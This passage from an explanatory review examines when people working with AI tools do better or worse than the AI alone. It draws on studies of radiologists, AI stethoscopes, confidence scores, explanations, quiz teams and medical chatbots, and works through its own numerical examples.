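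Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the radiologists used the AI, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's predictions. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would be best handled by the two together. The experiment used an image classifier from 2019, and the researchers caution that the advice to keep the two apart may not hold for generative AI.

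### When does more information make decisions worse?

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this double counting, known as correlation neglect, into a general model. For common measures of error, they prove that

Gain from the AI = marginal value of its information − behavioral penalty

The marginal value of an AI's output is how much an ideal decision-maker who already knows what the operator knows would gain from seeing it. The behavioral penalty is how much the real operator loses by using the output imperfectly. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the operator would do better without the AI, however accurate it is.

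The marginal value of an AI's output depends on information overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the operator already has. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one flag is available, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the same patient on independent evidence, it is 83%. But if the AI has only repeated the physician's reading of the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%. A physician who assumed the two flags were independent would greatly overestimate the chance of disease.

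A simpler example, calculated here and not taken from the paper, shows how the two terms change with overlap. A person averages four independent readings of a quantity, each with an error variance of 1, so her average has an error variance of 0.25. An AI averages two readings. The person combines the two averages as if they were independent, giving hers a weight of 4/6 and the AI's 2/6. The table shows the error variance of the result, where lower is better.

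| AI's two readings | Error variance as combined | Best possible | Marginal value | Behavioral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both new | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0 |
| One shared with the person | 0.222 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| Both shared with the person | 0.278 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.028 |

If both readings are new, the person has six readings and gives each the ideal weight of 1/6. The error variance is 6 × (1/6)² = 0.167. If one is shared, the person counts it twice, giving it a weight of 2/6 and the other four 1/6 each. The variance is then 4 × (1/6)² + (2/6)² = 0.222. If both are shared, two readings get double weight and the variance is 2 × (1/6)² + 2 × (2/6)² = 0.278, which is worse than the 0.25 the person had without the AI.

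When the operator and the AI share one reading, most of the lost benefit comes from having less new information, and double counting does little harm. When they share two readings, double counting causes all the harm.

Amin and colleagues then ask what happens as the AI improves while the overlap stays fixed. They argue that the overlap depends mostly on the field, because an AI that draws more evidence from the same pool will pick up new and familiar items in about the same proportion. They find three patterns. The table uses the settings from their charts and the thresholds from their formulas. An AI strength of 1 means the AI's evidence is as precise as the person's.

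| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI gets stronger |
|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Person with AI up to a strength of about 1.5, then AI alone |
| Intermediate (0.67) | Person alone up to about 0.7, person with AI up to about 1.1, then AI alone |
| High (0.85) | Person alone up to 1, then AI alone |

Even a weak AI helps when less than half of its evidence overlaps with the person's. Above half, a weak AI does harm, and only an AI above a certain strength is worth showing to the person. With these settings, pairing the person with the AI is never the best choice once the overlap exceeds 0.75. The boundary at one half is the same for every setting, but the upper boundary rises as the person's own evidence becomes more precise.

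In all three patterns the AI alone eventually outperforms the person using it, and Amin and colleagues call automation "ultimately unavoidable" if AI improves while people's use of it doesn't. That condition matters because, in their model, someone who combined the evidence correctly would always do at least as well as the AI alone. The model also assumes that people know exactly how accurate the AI is, whereas the radiologists gave it too little weight. Underweighting the AI partly offsets the error of counting shared evidence twice. If the person in the four-reading example halved the AI's weight to 1/6, the variance would fall from 0.278 to 0.257 with two shared readings but rise from 0.167 to 0.188 with two new ones. Underweighting therefore does the most harm when the AI has the most new information to add.

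The model hasn't yet been tested against measured overlap, but it suggests that a hospital choosing between two tools should compare both their accuracy and what each detects that its staff would miss.

### Tools that operators leave unused

An operator who never turns the tool on gets no benefit from it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026), the trial mentioned earlier, is a large-scale example. The trial randomly assigned 205 British family practices to receive the AI stethoscopes and training or to continue as usual. The device records heart sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds and checks for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease.

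After a year, practices with the stethoscopes had not diagnosed more heart failure than the others (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The interval makes an increase of more than about 2% unlikely, according to the statistics blog StatsChat (2026). Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease didn't increase significantly either.

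Clinicians used the AI stethoscopes very little. The 96 practices that received them had about 702,000 registered patients. Over the year, 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each, covering at most 1.8% of the patients. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the devices or used them infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*.

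The researchers give practical reasons. Mihir Kelshiker told Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that the stethoscope added steps to routine care and worked poorly with the practices' electronic records. The trial did not test the effect of false alarms, but they may have contributed, since about two-thirds of the patients the stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it.

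The researchers also compared patients who had an AI examination with patients who didn't. Doctors diagnosed heart failure 2.33 times as often in the examined group, which the researchers take as a sign that the device works when doctors use it. But the trial's published protocol let clinicians decide when to use the device, so this comparison was not randomized. A doctor is more likely to examine the heart of a patient who is short of breath, and such a patient is more likely to have heart failure whichever stethoscope the doctor uses. Kelshiker and colleagues describe the association as independent, which normally means they adjusted for known differences between the patients, but medical records rarely capture everything that made a doctor suspicious.

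The randomized result also makes it doubtful that the device caused the whole difference. If the examined patients had been at average risk, multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would have raised the total across the practices by up to 2.4%, which is slightly above the top of the trial's interval. If they were at higher risk, as seems likely, the increase should have been even larger. The device may well help some patients, but the trial can't show how many because so few doctors kept using it.

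## What do operators understand of an output, and do explanations help?

An operator can know an output's content, how certain the AI is of it, how the AI reached it, and which kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong. To catch a wrong output, she needs information that differs between right and wrong outputs. The table applies this test to the imaginary radiologist whose software marks suspicious spots on X-rays.

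| What she understands | Example | When it exposes a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| What the output says | The mark means a suspected tumor | She has other evidence that contradicts it |
| How certain the AI is | The software gives the mark a score of 60% | Wrong marks tend to get lower scores than right ones |
| How the AI reached it | The software responded to a bright spot beside a rib | She can check that reason against the X-ray |
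| Where the AI fails | The software often mistakes rib shadows for tumors | The failures follow a pattern she can recognize |

To catch an error, an operator must understand the output and have something to compare it with. The physician who caught GPT-4's mistake about a fever, for example, already knew the usual threshold.

### Learning where an AI fails

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works or behaves. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied one part of it, the operator's beliefs about when the AI is wrong.

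In their experiments, online workers inspected objects on an imaginary production line with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so the workers had no relevant expertise. They could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed, and they saw the result after every choice.

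In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red circles, but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones and lost money again. After about 45 rounds the worker had mostly stopped making mistakes, and eventually worked out that color didn't matter. On average, workers' choices moved closer to the best possible ones with practice.

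Workers did better when the objects had fewer features and when a single description, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's failures. Random exceptions made learning harder. If Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the description and never wrong about the others, workers still improved. If it was also wrong about 15% of the others, only about half of the workers chose the best action, and this hardly changed with practice. This may be partly because the best action paid so little. Accepting Marvin's verdict on one of those other objects earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed on them.

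Operators probably learn less easily than these results suggest. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, but this may have removed some who tried and failed. Marvin's errors also followed a rule based on a few visible features, and the errors of a real AI are usually messier.

Developers may be able to spare operators from learning such patterns through their own mistakes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test an AI on different groups of cases and tell operators how it performs on each. A radiologist could then read about the rib shadows on her first day, if the developers had thought to test for them.

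### When a more accurate update makes the pair worse

A mental model can also go out of date. For *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same group replaced Marvin halfway through 150 rounds with a version that was 85% accurate instead of 80%. When the new version made errors on objects that the old one had judged correctly, workers scored lower than those who kept the old version. Their performance stabilized after they learned the new pattern of failures. An update that added no such errors improved workers' scores.

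The payoffs from the first experiment show how this can happen. Suppose the old version is wrong about 20 of every 100 objects, all small circles, and a worker has learned to override it on exactly those. She accepts the other 80 verdicts and earns $3.20. The new version is wrong about only 15 objects, but 10 of them are large squares, which the old version always got right. Until she notices the change, she still accepts 80 verdicts, of which 70 are now right and 10 wrong. She earns $1.20 (70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents), which is $2.00 less than before. If she knew the new pattern, she could earn $3.40, 20 cents more than with the old version.

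Developers can measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example this is 70 out of 80, or 88%. Developers can also penalize new errors during training, though this usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. An incompatible update does harm for longer when operators are slower to discover the new errors. Marvin's workers saw the result of every choice immediately, but radiologists in breast screening don't get feedback that quickly.

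### Confidence that helps and confidence that doesn't

A confidence score is a more direct way to tell the operator which outputs to doubt. Its value depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the AI is right, so a calibrated AI is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Discrimination is the extent to which confidence is higher for right outputs than for wrong ones.

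An AI can have either property without the other. Suppose two AIs each get 70 out of 100 cases right.

| | Stated confidence | Outputs | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI A | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| AI B | 99% | 60 | 57 |
| AI B | 90% | 40 | 13 |

AI A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every output the same score, so the score doesn't help the operator choose which outputs to reject. AI B is badly overconfident, since only a third of the outputs it rates at 90% are right, but its scores separate good outputs from bad ones fairly well.

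Suppose the operator would get 60% of any group of cases right on her own. With AI A, she can do no better than accept every output and get 70 of 100 cases right. With AI B, she can accept the 60 outputs rated at 99%, of which 57 are right, and judge the other 40 cases herself, getting 24 right, for a total of 81. To do this, she has to know that outputs this AI rates at 90% are right only about a third of the time. If she takes the scores at face value, she accepts everything and again gets 70.

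Discrimination therefore determines how much the operator could gain, and calibration helps her choose the score below which to stop accepting outputs. Developers can often correct poor calibration by relabelling the scores, for instance changing AI B's 90% to 33%. Poor discrimination is harder to correct, because relabelling cannot separate outputs that have the same score.

The earlier proof that a less accurate AI can be the better adviser comes from *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper by ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers, who also tested the idea on people. Their 110 participants watched colored dots move down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colors was most common. They then saw an AI's answer with its confidence, could change their own answer, and learned whose answer had been right. Each participant did this 100 times with one of five AIs.

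The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.50, the scores are no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and at 1 they separate the two perfectly.

| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | Participants before advice | Participants after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
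| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, final accuracy rose by 11 points as the AI's confidence became more informative. The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the people it advised, but their final accuracy was 11 points higher than that of people advised by the 66% AI with useless confidence scores. If participants' errors were unrelated to the AI's, someone who knew exactly when the AI in the last row was right would have scored about 81% (55% plus 57% of the remaining 45%), so participants achieved most of the possible gain.

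The experiment made it unusually easy to learn what the scores meant, because the task was simple and people saw the right answer after every trial. Only 21 to 23 participants used each AI, and a discrimination of 0.99 would be hard to achieve in a working system. Li and Steyvers also examined 102 variants of older open language models and found large differences in discrimination. More accurate models usually discriminated better, but some with low accuracy discriminated well.

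Those figures for language models come from the probabilities the models assign to possible answers. Chatbot users usually see only text, and must infer the model's confidence from the wording. If answers with low and high probabilities sound equally assured, the probabilities don't help the reader, however well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and others, which found that people were better at identifying right answers when the model's explanations conveyed its confidence well.

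Comparing confidence scores from different AIs can also mislead operators. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded two tournaments in which nine teams of experienced quiz players worked with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the team answered first, then saw two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Choosing the more confident AI would have given the wrong answer, even though each AI's scores might have been useful for ranking its own answers.

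The teams cited confidence as their reason for only about 2% of decisions, and they were right in 52% of those. They still did well overall, getting 43% of the questions right before seeing the AIs' answers and 82% afterward. Someone who always picked the right AI when either was right would have scored 78%. The question writers had looked for questions on which people and AIs had different weaknesses, so this is a favorable case for complementarity.

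### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Showing operators the reasons for an output does not always improve results, although many researchers expected it to help them catch more errors. The best-known example is the law-school admission experiment that Gagan Bansal and others published in 2021, where explanations brought no improvement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) says this happened because the explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice.

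The participants and the AI were about equally accurate, so indiscriminately accepting more of the AI's answers would gain participants about as many points as it lost them. When an AI is more accurate than the operator, doing this raises the operator's score, and the higher score is easy to mistake for better understanding.

Mishra and colleagues' own experiment shows the difference. They asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 real listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each listing from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both. All participants saw the combined verdict, and some also saw the two separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both. The researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time.

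| Shown with the combined verdict | Decisions that were right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 68% | 44% |
| Separate verdicts | 63% | 72% | 36% |
| Explanation | 64% | 72% | 40% |
| Separate verdicts, each with an explanation | 67% | 77% | 35% |

When the screen showed more information, people followed right advice more often, but they did not reject wrong advice more often and apparently rejected it less. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′), calculated from these rates, rose only from about 0.3 to about 0.4. Even the best group scored eight points lower than participants would have by accepting all the advice.

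Across the groups, explanations raised the share of right decisions by about 3 percentage points, which was just statistically significant, while the separate verdicts raised it by a non-significant 2 points or so. Explanations alone did not measurably reduce how often people rejected wrong advice, so they were less harmful in that respect than the separate verdicts.

On listings where the separate verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 38% to 25%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing.

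Mishra and colleagues designed the study so that the combined verdict was right equally often whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but participants got no feedback that could have taught them this. It was reasonable to find agreement reassuring, since it may well be a good sign in a real system. The researchers describe the disagreement as going "unused", but it was equally uninformative, so participants lost nothing by ignoring it. The more general danger is that both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. People who treat them as independent opinions count shared evidence twice, as the radiologists did.

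The quiz teams also cited agreement more than any other cue, in 55% of their decisions. When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, but when the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams switched only 45% of the time. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team missed the right answer in 64.5% of cases. Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing, evidently doesn't stop people from looking for confirmation.

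### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Defenders of explanations reply that these experiments used the wrong kind of explanation. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation helps when the operator can use it to confirm or reject the AI's answer. Mishra and colleagues accept this as a likely reason for their own result. Their explanations told participants how the AI had assessed a car but contained no new evidence about the car or its value, so someone who didn't know what such a car should cost had no new way to check the verdict.

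The argument fits the view that operators often skip checks to save effort. In the earlier example, a two-minute check was worthwhile only if more than one output in 30 was wrong. If an explanation links to the deciding passage and cuts the check to 20 seconds, checking is worthwhile if more than one output in 180 is wrong. A careful operator would then start checking the outputs of a tool with a 1% error rate, which she had previously been right to accept unchecked.

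The links to court files may have helped the law students who reviewed debt cases because a link leads to evidence that exists independently of the AI. By contrast, a paragraph about why a car seems overpriced can sound just as convincing when the car isn't overpriced.

Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice its large errors. They suggest that people concentrated on the model's reasoning and looked less carefully at the case. If so, a long explanation of the AI's reasoning could be worse than none, unless it directs the operator back to evidence she can inspect.

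The quiz tournaments provide some evidence on what people trust in a language model's written reasoning. Gor and colleagues tested how well each of 57 features of the AIs' explanations predicted whether the answer was right and whether the team chose it. The best predictors of a right answer included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. The teams' choices were more closely related to surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations and how much of its wording matched the question.

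Whether the explanation rested on specific evidence in the question was among the best predictors of both. In one case, one AI agreed with the team's answer with 95% confidence, and a second gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second AI's citation because it came from the question itself, and they switched to its answer, which was right. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited particular clues.

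These are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned good or bad explanations to the teams. For example, it may be easier for an AI to cite evidence when the question is easy. A language model also scored the explanations for understanding and coherence, and its scores may partly reflect its ability to recognize correct answers. A person who doesn't know the answer can't judge an explanation that way, so the advice to judge AIs by the quality of their reasoning is harder to follow than it sounds.

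### Deciding whether to let the AI act

Sometimes an operator has to decide whether to use an AI before she sees its output, so she has no explanation or confidence score for that case and must rely on her mental model of where the AI fails. Teams in the quiz tournaments faced this decision because they could mute an AI for the rest of the game. On the opening questions, any player or AI could interrupt with an answer, and a wrong interruption lost the team points and excluded all its members from that question. One team muted its AI after it heard the beginning of a description of a large-headed man in a multi-colored top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the right answer was Christ.

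An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. Teams also muted more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and that these teams gained 79% of what they could have gained if they had known in advance how each AI would perform.

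Their timing was much less accurate. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. Late muting is partly unavoidable, because a team has to see an AI fail before it has a reason to mute it. These estimates are uncertain, since we can't know whether a player would have answered correctly if the AI had been muted.

Teams got better at using the AIs' advice as the tournament went on. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75%. Some of this increase may be due to the questions, since the topics changed from game to game, but the increase suggests that skilled people can learn which AI to believe when they soon find out which one was right.

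### Do physicians learn from contrary evidence?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would learn from evidence that an AI was wrong. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

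The labels made no difference to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

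| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug far more often to patients labelled highly sensitive and rated it about 20 points more effective for them. In the second experiment, they also judged a useless drug to have a substantial effect.

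The first experiment was harder to learn from than it seems, because acting on the AI's labels made them look true. An average physician treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. About 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would recover, so someone who counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. Only comparing the treated patients in each group would have revealed that both had the same 70% recovery rate. Even that comparison is unreliable with so few patients, since a gap of 14 percentage points in either direction could easily arise by chance.

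This can't explain the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients in each group recovered whatever the physicians did. The average physician left 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, which was good evidence that the drug was unnecessary.

Some of the physicians' apparent belief that the useless drug worked may come from misreading the rating scale. Their ratings for the "highly sensitive" group, 70 and 68, nearly match the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. Some physicians may have reported that rate without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened without the drug. But treated patients in the other group recovered just as often, so this misreading can't explain why physicians rated the drug lower for that group.

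Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody told the physicians whether the AI had passed any tests, and physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers still argue that the physicians should have rated the drug according to the recoveries they saw. That criticism is strongest for the second experiment, where the evidence was clearer. It is less clear that the AI was responsible, because no group received labels from a human expert. The same team had found a similar pattern in a study of members of the public, which did not present the labels as coming from an AI. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI and their views of this AI's reliability did not predict how much they followed the labels.

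Feedback partly explains the difference from Marvin's workers and the quiz players. A wrong verdict from Marvin cost money at once, and a wrong quiz answer was obvious as soon as the team heard the right one. A physician could not tell from a single recovery that a label was wrong, because some patients in each group would recover anyway. Outcome feedback may therefore teach operators little about an AI that predicts risks or responses to treatment unless someone compares outcomes across many patients, even though the re-analysis of 74 papers tentatively linked such feedback to better joint performance.

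## Why can a person with a chatbot do worse than the chatbot alone?

A chatbot usually has only what the user types, unlike an AI that reads X-rays, which analyzes the same image whatever the radiologist does. A conversation can therefore go wrong before the chatbot answers, if the user leaves out or misstates something important. Even when the chatbot makes a correct suggestion, the user may overlook it or choose something else.

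Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the combined effect in a randomized study led from the University of Oxford. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through up to two of ten written medical scenarios. The scenarios covered conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain, and included irrelevant details about the patient's life. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

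Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any condition on that list counted as correct.

Three groups each used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

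| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Just under half | Not significantly different from people using a chatbot |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies the "just under half" in the table. The chatbots therefore did not achieve even augmentation, at least compared with people who could search the web. When choosing a course of action, all four groups tended to underestimate the problem's urgency.

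Scoring partly explains the gap of about 60 points between models and participants on the first question, because a longer list of conditions is more likely to include a relevant one. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for all the relevant conditions will probably name more. The question about the course of action had only one right answer, and the gap was about 13 points. The models averaged 56% and participants 43%. For Llama 3, the gap on this question was not statistically significant.

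### Where the right answers were lost

To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario was about gallstones.

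Some omissions came from how people used the chatbot. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One user seems to have withheld information on purpose, to test whether the model's suggestions fitted it.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Across the whole study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the full scenario.

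It can be hard to say whether the user or the model was at fault. Two participants described symptoms of the same condition, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. One reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and the model advised rest in a dark room. The other reported the worst headache ever, which had come on suddenly, and the model advised emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model's response to similar messages, but only the second user mentioned sudden onset, one of the main warning signs of such a bleed. Still, the first user's mention of a stiff neck and sensitivity to light should have been enough for the model to treat the headache as a possible emergency.

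Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions users finally named, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The transcripts can't show whether users missed the right suggestion or saw it and rejected it. One user explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident", but readers often have only the wording to judge confidence by.

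The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient and consulted the same models. These simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did but much less often than models given the full scenario. They were instructed to use everyday language and keep their messages short, so the setup itself caused some loss of information. Across the scenarios, simulated users' scores on conditions were unrelated to real users' scores, so the simulation didn't predict where people would struggle.

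### How modest losses multiply

The chatbot's knowledge helps only if four steps succeed in order. The numbers in this example are invented, and the chance given for each step assumes that the earlier ones succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance that everything has gone right so far |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives the model the facts it needs | 85% | 85% |
| The model suggests the right condition | 95% | 81% |
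| The user notices the suggestion | 80% | 65% |
| The user chooses it over the alternatives | 75% | 48% |

Suppose users give a chatbot the necessary facts 85% of the time, the chatbot then suggests the right answer 95% of the time, users notice that suggestion 80% of the time, and they choose it 75% of the time once they have noticed it. Together, these steps lead to a right answer only 48% of the time. Making the chatbot perfect would raise this to 51%. If users always gave the necessary facts, the result would be 57%, and if they always chose the right suggestion once they had noticed it, 65%. The example leaves out users who reach the right answer without the chatbot's help.

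In the Oxford figures, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the full scenario, so roughly 72% of the models' right answers reached users. Users then named a relevant condition in about 34% of cases. They therefore adopted at most half of the right suggestions, and probably fewer, since some users may have thought of the condition themselves.

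If better conversations had brought the first figure back up to 95% but users had still kept only half of the right suggestions, they would have named a relevant condition about 47% of the time, roughly as often as the control group did without a chatbot.

### Physicians and laboratory novices

Physicians should lose less at each step because they know which facts matter and can judge the chatbot's suggestions. In the 2023 trial by Goh and colleagues, they also had the whole case in writing. Yet physicians with GPT-4 scored only two points higher than those without it, and well below GPT-4 alone. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot, so they did not simply ignore it.

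Goh and colleagues suggest that different prompts may explain the gap. The researchers had refined theirs in advance, while the physicians wrote their own, and five of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had never used a chatbot before. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that physicians may have held on to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. It also warns that the result doesn't prove GPT-4 made no difference. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, so a modest benefit is still possible.

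Other trials with physicians have had better results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians were randomly assigned to answer questions about how to manage a patient's care with or without GPT-4, and those who had it scored higher. That trial started at almost the same time as the one on diagnosis and used the same chatbot, so a better model can't explain the difference. The set procedure in *From Tool to Teammate* also improved physicians' scores with GPT-4.

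In a more recent trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of simulated consultations when they had an AI assistant and 65% when they didn't. The statistically adjusted gain was 12 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 23. In all three trials, then, people did better with AI than without it.

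In practical work, a user may understand the advice but be unable to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt biology tasks over eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use leading language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Only four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

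Language models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but those scores did not predict this result. However, with only nine successes in total, the trial can't rule out that the models more than doubled the chance of completing the sequence. Participants with language models also tended to get further through the individual tasks. The models were from mid-2025, and current ones may help more. The trial has no score for the AI alone, because a chatbot can't do laboratory work by itself, so it is evidence only about whether model scores predict what people achieve with a model.

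*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) examined the same problem using 396 questions from a standard benchmark and 7,336 conversations in which people tried to answer them with one of two language models. How accurate the models were on their own did not predict how accurate people were when using them. In the Oxford study, too, models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using them answered correctly.

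### Solo ability and the ability to work with an AI

Some people may lose much less of the chatbot's performance in conversation than others. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tried to measure this separately from how good people are at the task itself, using data on 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI.

Their method builds on item response theory, which testing organizations use to compare people who have answered questions of different difficulty. In its simplest form, the chance p of a right answer depends on the gap between the person's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

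log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

Riedl and Weidmann estimate each person's ability to work with an AI, κ, separately from their ability to work alone, θ. In a simplified version of their model, κ replaces θ when the person has the AI's help. Suppose two people both have a θ of 0 and face a question with a difficulty of 1. Each has a 27% chance of getting it right alone. If one has a κ of 1.5 and the other a κ of 0.5, their chances with the AI are 62% and 38%, a difference that testing them alone would not show.

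*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) gives statistical evidence that κ is a separate ability, not just θ plus a fixed bonus for having an AI. Treating the two abilities as separate improved the model's predictive score by 50.9 (standard error 10.2), far more than chance would produce. People who gained more from the AI on problems it could solve also tended to gain more on problems it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80), which is hard to explain if they were only copying its answers.

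Riedl and Weidmann found that people with better theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, did better with the AI but not on their own. When a user's attention to the AI's perspective rose or fell during the work, the quality of the AI's replies also changed. This fits the Oxford transcripts, since a person who considers what information the model lacks is less likely to leave out where the pain is.

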